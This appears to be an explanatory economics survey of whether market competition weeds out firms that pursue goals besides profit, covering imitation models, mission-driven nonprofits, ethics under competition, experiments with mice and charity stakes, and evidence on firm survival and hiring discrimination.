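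Enke and Friedman expected competition to leave price equal to cost, and here it does so with only two firms. But the survivors are not maximizing profit. With B producing 60 units, A could cut its output to 30, which would raise the price to 60 and give A a profit of 900. B would then earn 1,800, so A, which copies whichever firm did better, would return to 60 units and earn nothing. An economist who assumed profit maximization would wrongly predict an output of 40 units each and a price of 70.

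Vega Redondo's result can also arise without imitation. Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen argue that imitation poorly describes how businesses replace what fails, since a board that fires a manager hires someone with new ideas, not someone who will copy a competitor. In their model, the firms with the lowest profit switch to a randomly chosen behavior. The industry again settles where no single firm can earn more than the others by changing its behavior, which in the example above is still 60 units each.

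The price doesn't always fall to cost, however. In one of their examples, two firms sell similar but not identical goods, production costs nothing, and each firm sets its own price. If each firm maximized its profit, both would charge 0.80, and if they colluded, they would charge 1.00. Selection leads them to charge 0.67, which is lower than either price but still well above cost.

Vega Redondo's result also depends on his assumption that all firms have the same costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, prove that with even the slightest difference in costs, every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount will occur some of the time in the long run. In the example, suppose A's unit cost is 29 instead of 30 and both firms make 60 units. If A tries 59, the price rises to 31, and A earns 118 while B earns 60. B sees that A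 did better and copies the cut, although A's advantage came mostly from its lower cost. Output can therefore drift down as well as up. When Apesteguia and colleagues ran laboratory markets to test their proof, though, output stayed close to the competitive level.

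## Models in which owners value something besides profit

The owners in the models discussed so far want money, even if some of them are patient or misjudge how to earn it. Economists have also modelled owners who care about what their firm makes or how it makes it. In some of these models, competition drives out the firms that maximize profit.

Lakdawalla and Philipson (1998), in *Nonprofit Production and Competition*, argued that earlier work had confused an owner's wish for something besides profit with the legal status of a nonprofit. They treated the wish as given and the status as the owner's choice.

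### When mission-driven firms drive out businesses

*Medical Care Output and Productivity in the Nonprofit Sector*, a later chapter by Philipson and Lakdawalla (2001), contains their simplest statement of the mechanism. A clinic owner who would give up $2 to see one more patient treated behaves exactly like a profit maximizer who receives $2 more per patient than the clinic charges.

Suppose a clinic that does y check-ups a day has costs of y² + 100 dollars, counting normal profit as a cost. The cost per check-up is y + 100/y, which is lowest, at $20, when the clinic does 10 check-ups a day. A profit maximizer expands until one more check-up would cost more than the price. The owner of a mission clinic, who values each check-up at $2 on top of the money it brings in, expands until one more would cost more than the price plus $2.

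| Price | Profit-maximizing clinic | Mission clinic | Value its owner puts on the check-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 | 11 check-ups, profit of $21 | 12 check-ups, profit of $20 | $24 |
| $20 | 10 check-ups, breaks even | 11 check-ups, loss of $1 | $22 |
| $18 | Closes (would lose $19) | 10 check-ups, loss of $20 | $20 |
| $16 | Closes (would lose $36) | Closes (would lose $37) | $18 |

At $18, every profit maximizer has already left. The mission clinic loses $20 a day, but its owner thinks the check-ups are worth $20, so she is just willing to stay open.

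The effect on the industry depends on how many such owners there are. Suppose a town needs 1,000 check-ups a day whatever the price. If it has 30 mission clinics, they do 330 check-ups at a price of $20, and 67 profit-maximizing clinics do the other 670. The price stays at $20 because more profit maximizers would open if it were higher, and some would close if it were lower. With 91 or more mission clinics, the town no longer needs the profit maximizers, and the price drops below $20, reaching $18 with 100 mission clinics.

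Mission clinics can therefore lose market share even when none of them is in financial trouble. If demand in the town with 30 mission clinics grows to 1,500 check-ups, new profit-maximizing clinics do all the extra check-ups, and the mission clinics' share falls from 33 to 22 percent. The selection argument also implies a falling share, so shares alone can't show whether competition is eliminating mission clinics.

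Conversely, an owner who thinks each unit she sells does $2 of harm acts as if the price were $2 lower. She needs a price of $22 to stay in business, but profit-maximizing rivals will hold it at $20. Competition in this model therefore eliminates owners whose mission is restraint, as Friedman would have expected, although it favours owners whose mission is to produce more.

### Who pays for the loss

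The model has the owner or donor cover the clinic's $20 daily shortfall with their own money, and it doesn't address how long that money will last. Friedman had made an exception for firms that outsiders keep supplied with resources, so Lakdawalla and Philipson's result mainly shows how much that exception can cover, rather than refuting him. If enough outsiders are willing to pay, the exception covers the whole industry. Without them, the clinic in the example uses up its capital and closes.

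Philipson and Lakdawalla describe donors as investors who take their return in kind. They are responding to the view, which they trace to a 1972 article by Alchian and Harold Demsetz, that nonprofits waste money because nobody inside can pocket the savings. They reply that donors have the same reason as shareholders to move their money to whoever uses it best. That seems hasty, because donors rarely see the care their money bought, while shareholders can easily check their dividends.

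The clinic can also fund its mission from sources other than donors. If a tax exemption saves it $20 a day, it breaks even at $18 without donations. A clinic with a cost advantage, such as a cheap old building, can pay for its mission out of economic rent. Staff can also pay for it by accepting lower wages.

The tax exemption also explains which firms become nonprofits. The nondistribution constraint costs an owner something only when there is a profit to distribute. A mission clinic makes no profit at a price of $20 or less, so its owner gains the exemption and loses nothing by accepting the constraint. Where competition is weak and profits are high, even an owner with a mission may prefer to keep the right to take money out. Lakdawalla and Philipson therefore predict that the nonprofit share of an industry rises with the number of firms in it and falls as public subsidies pay for more of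 the demand. They report that data on long-term care in US states from 1989 to 1994 fit these predictions, but Malani, Philipson and David (2003), in *Theories of Firm Behavior in the Nonprofit Sector*, point out that the effect of subsidies was not statistically significant.

### Valuing output and valuing inputs

The mission clinic does more check-ups than its rivals, but it does them as cheaply as anyone could. An owner can also care about which inputs her firm uses. Suppose nurses cost $30 an hour and an owner values each hour of nursing at $6 because she likes to see a well-staffed clinic. She will hire as if nurses cost $24. Her clinic will then use more nursing than the cheapest method requires, so its costs will be higher at every level of output. The owner of the bakery that buys only from local farms has the same kind of preference.

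Philipson and Lakdawalla looked for both preferences in a 1995 survey of US nursing homes. Nonprofit homes had about 6.5 more beds than for-profit ones (roughly 5 percent), which fits a preference for output. They also used about 30 percent more registered nurses, 23 percent more nurses' aides and 25 percent more staff overall than for-profit homes with the same number of beds. A preference for output alone would not explain the extra staff. Either the owners valued staffing for itself or the extra staff gave residents better care. It is hard to tell which from the survey, because its main measure of quality was an index of the services each home offered.

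Valuing output can even make a firm keener to cut costs. At a price of $20, a saving of $1 per check-up is worth $11 a day to the mission clinic and $10 to its rival. Philipson and Lakdawalla conclude that nonprofits have more reason to invest in cost-reducing research, unless their tax breaks are so large that costs hardly matter to them.

### Whether competition wears down ethics

The owner in the clinic example values a check-up at $2 however poor she becomes. Shleifer's *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) instead treats ethical conduct as a normal good, meaning something people buy more of as their income rises. Suppose the owner values one more check-up at 0.2 percent of her income. That is $2 when she earns $1,000 a week. If competition halves her income, the value falls to $1, and she will quit when the price drops below $19 rather than $18.

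Shleifer's main example is child labour. If children cost less to employ than adults, even after allowing for what they produce, a firm that hires them can cut its price. Competitors with no profit to spare must then hire children too or close. Those with some profit to spare can refuse for a while, but the lower price reduces their profit and the amount they are willing to sacrifice. In this example, a firm usually survives but gives up its goal of avoiding child labour.

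He applies the same reasoning to corruption and reaches a more specific prediction, that competition between firms spreads only bribes that lower their costs. An importer who bribes a customs officer to waive a tariff saves money and can undercut honest rivals. A bribe for a permit that the firm was entitled to anyway raises its costs, and the firm has good reason to complain to the police. Officials who bought their jobs may spread both kinds, though.

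Shleifer argues that a firm's ability to resist competitive pressure depends on its rents. Protests can persuade Nike not to use child labour because its brand earns it extra profit, but they have little effect on a subcontractor that earns none. He also thinks competition will probably improve ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and people pay more for ethical conduct as they get richer. He supports these claims with examples rather than measurements, and the long-run benefit would not help a firm that has to match its rivals' prices this year.

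Dewatripont and Tirole (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Morality of Markets*. Their main result is that the intensity of competition doesn't affect the ethical standard a firm chooses, even if customers prefer firms with low standards.

Suppose a doctor could charge $30 more per visit and keep the same patients if she signed any sick note they asked for, but she values being strict at $40 a visit.

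| Profit per visit if she is lax | Profit per visit if she is strict | Strict profit plus the $40 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $70 | $110 |
| $40 | $10 | $50 |
| $20 | −$10 | $30 |

Competition lowers her profit as we go down the table, but strictness always leaves her $10 a visit better off by her own lights. In general, a firm in this model raises its standard a until

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a).

Here W′ is the good that a slightly higher standard does per unit sold, α is the weight the owner gives to that good, c′ is the extra cost per unit, and φ′ is the price cut needed to keep customers. The number of customers does not appear, so how easily they could go elsewhere makes no difference. Under stronger competition, a firm with a high standard loses more customers, as critics of markets say, but it also loses less profit on each one, and the two effects cancel.

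The cancellation requires that owners care about their conduct in proportion to how much they sell, that the cost of a higher standard also rise in proportion to sales, and that prices be free to move. If a doctor instead values being strict at $4,000 a year however many patients she sees, she will be strict if she has 100 visits a year and lax if she has 200. If a regulator fixes her fee, she can't make up for strictness by charging less, so competition pushes standards down when patients want laxity and up when they care about ethics.

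Prices can also stop moving because the firm runs out of money, as in the last row of the table. The strict doctor is willing to continue at a loss of $10 a visit, as the mission clinic is at $18, but each can do so only if somebody covers the loss. If nobody does, the doctor has to relax her standard until it costs her no more than $20. As competition squeezes the lax doctors' profit toward zero, the standard she can afford approaches theirs. Dewatripont and Tirole prove that when customers prefer low standards and competition is very intense, every firm, including nonprofits, ends up at the standard of the least ethical for-profit supplier. One for-profit firm entering a market of nonprofits is enough to cause this. They conclude that governments should protect nonprofits from for-profit rivals in such markets rather than weaken competition everywhere.

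Shleifer agrees with Dewatripont and Tirole about firms with no profit to spare. *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (Ponthière and Stevens, 2024) formalizes this by requiring every firm to break even, as Shleifer implicitly does. The harder it is for a firm to break even, the less its owner's ethics affect what it does, and under perfect competition they may not matter at all. This holds even when customers favour ethical firms, a case that Dewatripont and Tirole had not covered. For firms that still make money, Shleifer expects standards to slip as profits fall, while Dewatripont and Tirole expect them to hold until the firm reaches its break-even point. Who is right depends on whether giving up the same amount of profit for their ethics matters more to owners when they are poorer, which we can't determine from either model.

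Competition puts this pressure only on ethics that the owner pays for. If the doctor's receptionist and landlord admire her strictness enough to accept a total of $30 less per visit, she can match the lax doctors' price however strong the competition is. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the scruples of customers, workers and investors still affect what firms do when competition is so strong that the owner's scruples no longer do.

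### Three theories of the nonprofit

Real nonprofits may not look like the mission clinic. Malani and colleagues put three theories into one model and compared the theories' predictions with studies of US health care.

In the altruism theory, which includes Lakdawalla and Philipson's model, the people who run nonprofits value output or quality. In the cooperative theory, doctors control a nonprofit hospital and run it to raise their own incomes, keeping the medical staff small so that each gets a larger share. In the contract failure theory, a nonprofit has less to gain from cheating on quality that buyers can't check, so buyers will pay it more.

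Malani and colleagues compared the theories on eleven outcomes, and on only three did the evidence favour one theory over another.

| Nonprofits compared with for-profits | Altruism | Doctors' cooperative | Contract failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff for a given output | Same | Fewer doctors | More | More nurses and other staff |
| Total staff | More | Fewer doctors | No clear prediction | More |
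| Price for the same visible quality | Same | Same | Higher | No significant difference |

They weakly prefer the altruism theory and see little reason to accept the cooperative theory. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The price comparison comes from one study of nursing homes, which found a premium of about 5 percent for nonprofits in 1985 and none in 1995, and neither estimate was statistically significant. The staffing studies did not control for quality, so the extra nurses could reflect either better care or owners' preference for employing more nurses.

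Few studies can do better, partly because the theories share many predictions. All three predict that for-profits gain share when demand grows or government hospitals close, and that nonprofits have higher average costs. Researchers had mostly compared quality and costs, where the theories differ least and the findings conflict. Nobody had compared how nonprofits and for-profits change their output when prices change, although the theories differ there. And if altruistic owners care about quality that buyers can't check, their nonprofits will behave almost exactly as the theory of contract failure predicts.

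Friedman raised an objection to the altruism theory in 1970. An owner who wants to help the needy could run her firm for profit, buy services from the cheapest producer and give them away. The objection is strong in the town with 30 mission clinics, where each clinic loses $1 a day but residents get the same 1,000 check-ups at the same $20 that they would get without the clinics. Malani and colleagues suggest that the owner may want the satisfaction of serving people herself, or may be better placed than a donor to find the needy and make sure that the care is good.

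Malani and colleagues also doubt that donations explain why nonprofits dominate the hospital market, because donations make up a tiny fraction of hospitals' revenue. Tax exemption could explain it, but an owner who cares only about money could claim the exemption too and take the surplus as a large office and a company car. They note that the theories differ on what would happen if donations stopped. The altruism theory predicts that nonprofits would disappear, while contract failure predicts that some would survive because buyers trust them.

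## Laboratory and field experiments on competition and restraint

Several of these models depend on assumptions about how people behave. Vega Redondo's firms copy whichever rival earned the most, Dewatripont and Tirole's owners keep their scruples as competition grows, and the strict doctor can match her rivals' prices if her receptionist will work for less. Economists have tested versions of all three assumptions, mostly in laboratories with students playing for small sums and sometimes with people hired for real jobs.

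### Copying rivals in the laboratory

In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997) had 120 participants in Berlin run imaginary firms. Each market had four sellers of the same good, who chose how much to make in each of 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus their total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. If every seller maximized profit given the others' output, total output would be 79.2 and the price 20.8. If they all copied the most profitable seller, total output would in theory reach 99 in the long run, leaving a price of 1 and no profit.

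The researchers varied what sellers knew. Some had a calculator that worked out their most profitable output for any total the others might produce. After every round, some saw how much each rival had produced and earned.

| What sellers knew about demand and costs | Saw each rival's output and profit? | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, with the calculator | No | 82.6 |
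| Everything, with the calculator | Yes | 91.6 |
| Nothing | No | 93.6 |
| Only that conditions were fixed, the same for all sellers, and that more output meant a lower price | Yes | 96.4 |
| Nothing | Yes | 138.9 |

The top two rows give the cleanest comparison because those sellers differed only in whether they could see one another's results. At these average outputs, the four sellers would together earn about 1,360 a round without that information and about 680 with it. Sellers who saw a rival earn more by producing more apparently found it hard not to copy that rival, even though they had a calculator that showed a better choice.

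The other rows are harder to interpret, because ignorance alone also raised output. Sellers who knew nothing about the market and saw nothing of their rivals still produced 93.6. Sellers in the bottom row lost money in almost every round but could carry on because the researchers paid everyone a fixed sum each round that was larger than any possible loss. In a real industry, losses like these would have closed the firms or forced them to cut back.

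Whom people copy also matters. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005), in *Imitation*, ran a similar game with 162 participants over 60 rounds, in groups of three that changed every round. Players did not know how profits depended on output. Each would earn 900 a round if all three maximized their own profit, and nothing if all three chose the highest output. In the second half, players who saw their direct rivals' results earned 605 on average, those who saw the results of players in the same position in other groups earned 805, and those who saw both earned 691.

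A seller who produces too much looks successful to the direct rivals he hurts, as Schaffer's argument implies, but sellers in other markets see only that he earns less than he could. A bakery that copies the best bakeries in other towns will therefore tend to learn what is profitable, while one that copies the bakery across the street may bake too much.

Copying did not drive the players' profits to zero, however. Apesteguia and colleagues simulated players who copied the best result they saw four times out of five and otherwise chose at random. The simulated players who watched their direct rivals earned just 205. Only about a tenth of the real participants followed the copying rule in more than 80 percent of their decisions.

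The drift toward zero profit may also be temporary. Friedman, Huck and colleagues, in *From Imitation to Collusion*, found that groups of two or three sellers who saw only one another's outputs and profits pushed the price close to cost within 50 rounds. The game ran for 1,200 rounds, and the sellers later moved toward collusion. Most experiments last only 40 or 60 rounds, so they may record only an early stage that firms would later leave. An economist who assumed profit maximization would be wrong about both stages, since colluding sellers produce less than the output that would maximize each one's own profit.

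### Repeated choices and moral standards

In 2013 Falk and Szech published an experiment in which people could earn money by letting a mouse die. The mice were left over from animal research and would otherwise have been killed. Of the people who decided alone, 46 percent took €10 rather than save the mouse. Others bargained in buyer-seller pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Seventy-two percent of the sellers accepted or asked for €10 or less at least once in ten rounds. Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower moral values.

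In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (2013), Breyer and Weimann called Falk and Szech's claim unfounded and argued that the results pointed in exactly the opposite direction. Falk and Szech replied that their paper was about harm to third parties, and that their critics had misread it as being about whether markets are efficient.

A more serious problem was that the people who decided alone chose once, while the people in the market had ten rounds in which to agree to a trade. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of the market from the effect of repeated rounds. Their experiment in Zurich used money for a leprosy patient's surgery instead of a mouse. Participants could share up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the researchers would not donate the 60 francs that an operation in India costs. The table shows the proportion of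 participants who were willing to take 10 francs or less, based on each person's lowest price.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% |

The difference between the top left and bottom right cells almost exactly matches Falk and Szech's result, but nearly all of it comes from repetition. The remaining gap, between 69 and 75 percent, could easily be due to chance. When each person's median price is used instead of their lowest, both ten-round figures are 57 percent.

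That is only partly reassuring for a firm with a mission, since firms also make the same choice over and over. The share of people willing to take the money stayed about level from round to round, so standards did not steadily decay. But about 60 percent of those who decided alone for ten rounds changed their price at least once, and they account for the whole increase. The researchers suggest that behaving well in one round may have made people feel entitled to behave worse in another. A firm that must keep its commitment every time is more exposed to such lapses than one that must keep it only on average. The Zurich experiment did not test competition between sellers, however, because each market had only one pair of people. Falk and Szech also ran markets with several buyers and sellers, where competition drove prices down. They took the fall as further evidence that morals had eroded,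 though competition can lower prices without changing anyone's morals.

### Buyers and sellers of a harmless product

The only moral choice in Falk and Szech's market was not to trade, but real firms can often make a cleaner product at a higher cost. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling and Weber 2013) gave sellers that option in a laboratory market experiment with 517 participants in all. Six sellers each offered one unit, and five buyers could each buy one, which was worth 50 to them. A seller could make the unit for nothing, in which case its sale cost an uninvolved third person 60, or spend 10 to make a harmless one. Selfish people would trade only the harmful version, at a price of zero.

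The harmless version held a steady 44 percent of sales over 24 rounds. Buyers paid 2.7 more for it in the first six rounds and 4.8 more in the last six, when they covered about half of its extra cost and sellers covered the rest. When Bartling and Weber added two more sellers, prices fell, but the harmless version's share was 54 percent. The increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the fall that critics of competition would expect. Even when buyers had to pay a small fee to find out which products were harmful, the share was about 40 percent.

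These results fit Dewatripont and Tirole's claim that stronger competition does not change ethical standards as long as firms still make money. But the stakes were small. The harmless version cost 2.50 francs to make and spared the third person a loss of 15 francs. Since the researchers drew only one of the 24 rounds for payment, the expected cost per round was about 10 centimes.

A bigger problem is that no seller could fail or grow. Each one began every round with 100 units, whatever it had earned before, and could sell only one product a round. Suppose the harmful version sells for 10 and the harmless one for 14.8, so that their sellers make 10 and 4.8 a round. If they could reinvest their profits at the same rates of return, the seller of the harmful version would be about three times as large as the other after 24 rounds. And if the price of the harmful version dropped below about 5,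 the other seller would lose money on every sale unless buyers covered more of the extra cost. Buyers did pay a slightly larger premium in the market with eight sellers. But such a firm's survival depends on whether buyers would pay all of the extra cost for years, which the experiment didn't test.

In an extended version of the study, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2013) compared Switzerland with China. Participants in the two countries cared equally about others when they chose outside a market, but the harmful product was much more common in the Chinese markets. The 44 percent figure may therefore not hold for markets in general.

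Part of the difference seems to come from what people expect of one another. In *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior* (Bartling, Valero and colleagues, 2024), participants discussed how to behave before they started trading. The experiments involved close to 2,500 people in 187 markets, according to the University of Zurich's *Public Discourse Promotes Socially Responsible Behavior* (2024). Discussion generally raised the harmless version's share, and participants became more convinced that others supported responsible trade. In China the share rose to nearly 50 percent, Bartling said in an interview with the University of Zurich. That is about the Swiss level without discussion. When people could skip the discussion, most of the effect disappeared, which is a problem for using the method outside a laboratory, where people can always skip it.

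Bartling, Valero and Weber also raised buyers' incomes in a laboratory market and found that the buyers chose responsible products more often. This matches Shleifer's prediction that people spend more on ethical behavior as they get richer. But Shleifer also worried about owners whose profits had fallen because of competition, and the experiment did not test this because it changed only buyers' incomes.

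### Whether staff will pay for a mission

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested whether people will work for less at a socially responsible firm. She offered short jobs in two online marketplaces, told some workers, chosen at random, about the employer's social responsibility, and observed what pay workers would accept. In one experiment, the message barely lowered the average pay workers asked for, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have requested. In the other, workers who had read the message bid 44 percent less for the same job.

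The marketplaces were Elance, for freelancers such as programmers and designers, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, for tasks that pay pennies. According to Columbia Business School, where Burbano worked, workers probably accept less pay because they expect a responsible firm to treat them well too. If so, even selfish workers may accept less, in return for good treatment rather than for the mission itself. Her later experiments, reported in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (2019), complicate this explanation. A message about the employer's gifts to charity made workers more willing to do extra work, and those who cared most about others responded most strongly.

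To study who applies for jobs, Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List had their company advertise work analyzing pictures from Google Street View. Some of the advertisements said that the company helped disadvantaged children. Those advertisements drew 25 percent more applicants, according to WFAE (2019), a North Carolina radio station. The economists calculated that the company would have had to raise pay from $11 to almost $15 an hour to get the same increase. The people it recruited this way also analyzed more pictures and made fewer mistakes.

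The $4 figure is so large partly because pay had a weak effect on applications. It took a raise of about a third to attract a quarter more applicants. The figure doesn't mean that the same staff would have worked for $11 at this firm and insisted on $15 elsewhere.

Another of List's experiments had the opposite result. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired workers and told some of them about the firm's good works. In the working-paper version, which covers more than 3,000 workers, the share who shirked their main task was 20 percent higher among those who were told (for example, 6 percent rather than 5). List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which doing good in one respect makes people feel free to behave badly in another. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir suggested the same explanation for participants who lowered their price for forgoing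 the surgery.

Hedblom, Hickman and List's result partly reflects who chose to apply, while List and Momeni's concerns how people behave once hired. Both can be right, because a firm could attract better applicants with its mission and still need to supervise them. None of the researchers' firms depended on sales to survive, and the work was very different from the careers of the doctors or AI researchers whom mission-driven employers compete for.

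Even a lasting wage discount covers only a limited amount of extra cost. If wages make up half of a firm's costs and its staff accept 10 percent less, the savings cover a mission that adds up to 5 percent to its costs. The experiments mostly tested messages about charitable giving, which cost a firm little to send. A rival that gives a little to charity and advertises it might attract many of the same workers at far less cost than a firm that turns down profitable business on principle.

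## Business records on which firms grow and which close

The firms in these experiments could not go out of business, but real firms close every day, and government statisticians have tracked firms for decades through censuses and payroll records. If competition quickly removed firms that earn less than they could, the remaining firms in an industry should look much alike.

### How much rivals differ

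Plants in the same industry differ widely in productivity. Economists usually compare them by total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from a given amount of labour, materials and equipment. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), Syverson reported that in the average US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Output per worker varies even more, partly because some plants have more equipment per worker. Syverson (2004) found that output per worker was over 4 times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 10th, and over 7 times as high at the 95th as at the 5th.

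Individual plants do not keep their productivity rank, though. According to Syverson's survey, 60 to 80 percent of a plant's productivity lead or lag typically remains a year later. At that rate, a plant that starts out 92 percent ahead of another will be only 5 to 24 percent ahead after five years, and other plants will have moved to the top and bottom. Selection through growth takes decades to act on a modest gap, and by then a typical lead has mostly disappeared. The cost of a mission, by contrast, lasts as long as the firm keeps the mission.

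Management accounts for some of the gap. In 2007 Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen published a survey of 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the US, Britain, France and Germany. Interviewers asked managers about 18 practices, such as how they tracked production and dealt with poor performers, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive, as the selection argument predicts. But many very badly managed firms were still in business. They were more common where competition was weak and among family firms that had passed control to the eldest son.

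### What predicts closure

Most studies measure a plant's output by its sales in dollars, because few records include physical quantities. As a result, their measures of efficiency also reflect prices. Suppose two bread plants use the same inputs. One bakes 1,000 loaves and sells them for $1.00 each. The other bakes only 900 but sells them for $1.20 each, because shops trust it to deliver on time. The second plant is less efficient but makes more profit, because it takes in $1,080 and the first takes in $1,000.

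In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) separated a plant's efficiency from the demand for its products, meaning how much it can sell at a given price compared with its rivals. They studied US products uniform enough to measure in units, such as ready-mixed concrete, white bread, cardboard boxes and ice. More efficient plants charged lower prices, so their sales figures did not fully reflect their efficiency. Earlier studies had therefore understated how much both efficiency and demand help a plant survive.

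Demand mattered more than physical efficiency for whether a plant survived. A plant one standard deviation above average in demand (ahead of about five plants in six) was roughly 5 percentage points less likely to close before the next census, five years later. A plant equally far above average in physical efficiency was only about 1 point less likely to close.

Selection in these industries therefore removes unprofitable plants, and a plant can be unprofitable for reasons other than inefficiency. This is closer to Alchian's test, which requires only positive profits, than to Enke's stricter one. A bakery with high costs can last if enough people want its bread. But a concrete plant's advantage in demand probably comes from its location and its long dealings with particular builders, so we can't tell from these estimates whether buyers will pay for a firm's mission.

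### Whether selection has weakened

Selection also works by moving workers from less productive firms to more productive ones, a process that has slowed in the United States. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, considered two explanations. Firms might have become more alike in productivity, which would leave less reason for jobs to move, or they might respond less to differences in productivity.

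The data favored the second explanation. Productivity gaps within industries had widened, but a firm's productivity had less effect on whether it hired or shrank. The change was especially large among young high-tech firms. After 2000, their employment responded to productivity about half as strongly as at the 1990s peak in manufacturing, and about two thirds as strongly in the economy as a whole. With half the response, selection through growth takes about twice as long.

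In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentator objected that the years after 2000 include the recession of 2008–09, while the earlier years include no comparable recession, and that nobody knows how much this affects the result. The objection is reasonable, since a productive firm that can't borrow or find customers in a slump won't hire. In 2018, Decker and colleagues called the weaker response a significant drag on the whole economy's productivity, but in their 2020 article they described the evidence for this drag as "suggestive".

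### Employers who pay for a prejudice

Productivity records rarely include a firm's goals. A plant that produces half as much as its neighbour may have an owner with a mission other than profit, a bad manager, or old machines. Discrimination in hiring is an unusually good test case because economists can partly infer an owner's tastes from whom the firm employs.

Gary Becker argued in 1957 that an employer who dislikes employing women acts as if their wage were higher than it is. Suppose men and women do a job equally well, but men cost $30 an hour and women $25. An employer who would give up $7 to avoid each hour of a woman's work acts as if women cost $32, so he hires men. With 20 workers, he pays $100 an hour more than a rival who hires women. He gives up profit to avoid hiring certain workers, whereas the clinic owner gives it up to hire extra nurses.

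Becker expected competition to remove employers who are prejudiced against women, but only under certain conditions. A perfectly competitive market must have enough potential employers without the prejudice to take over the trade. In other markets, one unprejudiced employer is enough if he can enter and his costs per unit don't rise as he grows. Where nobody can enter, an unprejudiced employer can still buy an existing plant and hire more women.

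Becker pointed out an exception to this last route. An owner who dislikes employing women gains by selling to someone who doesn't mind. But an owner who enjoys employing men gets that pleasure on top of his profit, and a buyer interested only in money won't pay for it. The bakery owner who likes buying from local farms is in the same position, so she can turn down any offer based on profit alone, although competition for customers may still close her bakery.

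Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske (1998), in *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination*, tested the argument on 3,089 US manufacturing plants. They used each plant's share of its industry's output as a sign of how well it was sheltered from competition. Among the quarter of plants with the largest shares, those with a higher proportion of women were more profitable. A workforce with 10 percentage points more women went with profit 1.6 points higher, at nearly 29 percent of sales instead of about 27 percent. (These figures are high because this measure of profit does not subtract the cost of capital.) They found no clear relationship among the other plants.

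That fits Becker's account, in which only employers sheltered from competition can afford to act on their prejudice. Plants with more women might instead be more profitable for some other reason, such as their technology. If so, the result should have weakened when plants were compared within very narrow industries, but it became stronger.

Hellerstein and colleagues then followed the sheltered plants from 1990 to 1995. Plants that employed more women did not grow faster, in a comparison that counted closed plants as having shrunk by 100 percent. Plants with fewer women were slightly more likely to change owners, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

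But their test would have missed slow selection. Within the narrowest industries, plants with 10 percentage points more women had sales growth 0.4 points lower over the five years, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. If each extra dollar of capital supports a dollar of yearly sales, and plants reinvest a quarter of their extra profit, the plants with more women would grow about 2 points faster over five years, well inside the margin of error. Over fifty years, the same difference would leave the less profitable plants with about 18 percent less output than they would otherwise have had. Hellerstein and colleagues warned that five years may be too short.

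### Prejudiced employers that closed

Two other studies followed employers for longer and did find more closures. Pager (2016), in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, went back to employers from an experiment in which black and white applicants with similar qualifications had applied for the same jobs. Nearly a quarter of the employers had discriminated against the black applicants. Six years later 36 percent of those employers were out of business, compared with 17 percent of the rest. The gap remained after Pager allowed for size, sales and industry, according to The American Conservative's *Do Businesses Pay a Price for Racial Discrimination?*

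Becker's explanation may not account for a gap this large. An employer who turns down a black applicant for an entry-level job and hires an equally good white one at the same wage loses very little, which seems unlikely to double the chance of closing. Pager suggested that employers who discriminate may also make poor decisions in other parts of the business. If so, competition may be removing bad managers, some of whom are prejudiced.

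Weber and Zulehner's *Competition and Gender Prejudice* (2010) used Austrian social security records to follow 29,935 firms that opened between 1978 and 2003. It compared the share of women each firm employed a year after opening with the average for its industry. Firms in the lowest quarter closed at a rate about 20 percent higher than firms with a typical share. Among firms above the middle, employing a larger share of women made no difference to the closure rate, so a mild preference for men seems to cost too little to affect survival.

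Weber and Zulehner estimated that firms in the lowest quarter closed about 18 months earlier, compared with a median life of 6.25 years. The figure in months is rough because the median counts firms still open when the records ended in 2006 as if they had closed then. Across the whole sample, about 3 percent of firms closed in an average year. At that rate, 26 of every 100 firms close within ten years, and at a rate 20 percent higher, about 30 do. Competition does shorten the lives of the most prejudiced firms, but about 70 of every 100 are still open after ten years.

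Weber and Zulehner (2014) also found that prejudiced firms disappear faster in more competitive industries, as we would expect if competition is the cause.

A low share of women may reflect who applied for jobs, not what the owner wanted. To check this, Weber and Zulehner looked at firms that opened when men were taking most of the jobs in their region and industry. These firms also seemed more likely to close, though the estimates were imprecise. If that is right, an expensive workforce hurts a firm whatever the owner's reasons for hiring it, as Alchian would have expected. But the social security records don't include profits, so nobody can check directly whether these firms earned less.

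### Closed, sold or changed

A firm's number can disappear from the Austrian register because the firm failed, because someone bought it, or because it got a new number. To tell these cases apart, Weber and Zulehner did not count a firm as closed if a large part of its staff moved together to the same new employer. By 2006, 26 percent of the start-ups had closed by this definition, 27 percent had disappeared in some other way, and 47 percent were still open. Treating every disappearance as a failure would have about doubled the count of failures.

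New firms are just as easy to miscount. Of the 51,695 firms that appeared to be new, 42 percent were existing firms under a new number or groups of workers who had left another employer together.

When a firm with a mission is sold, the sale may end the mission or give it a richer backer, and researchers can't tell which from payroll records. Most of the US studies also follow plants rather than firms, which makes firm failure harder to identify, because a healthy company can close a plant and a failing one can sell it.

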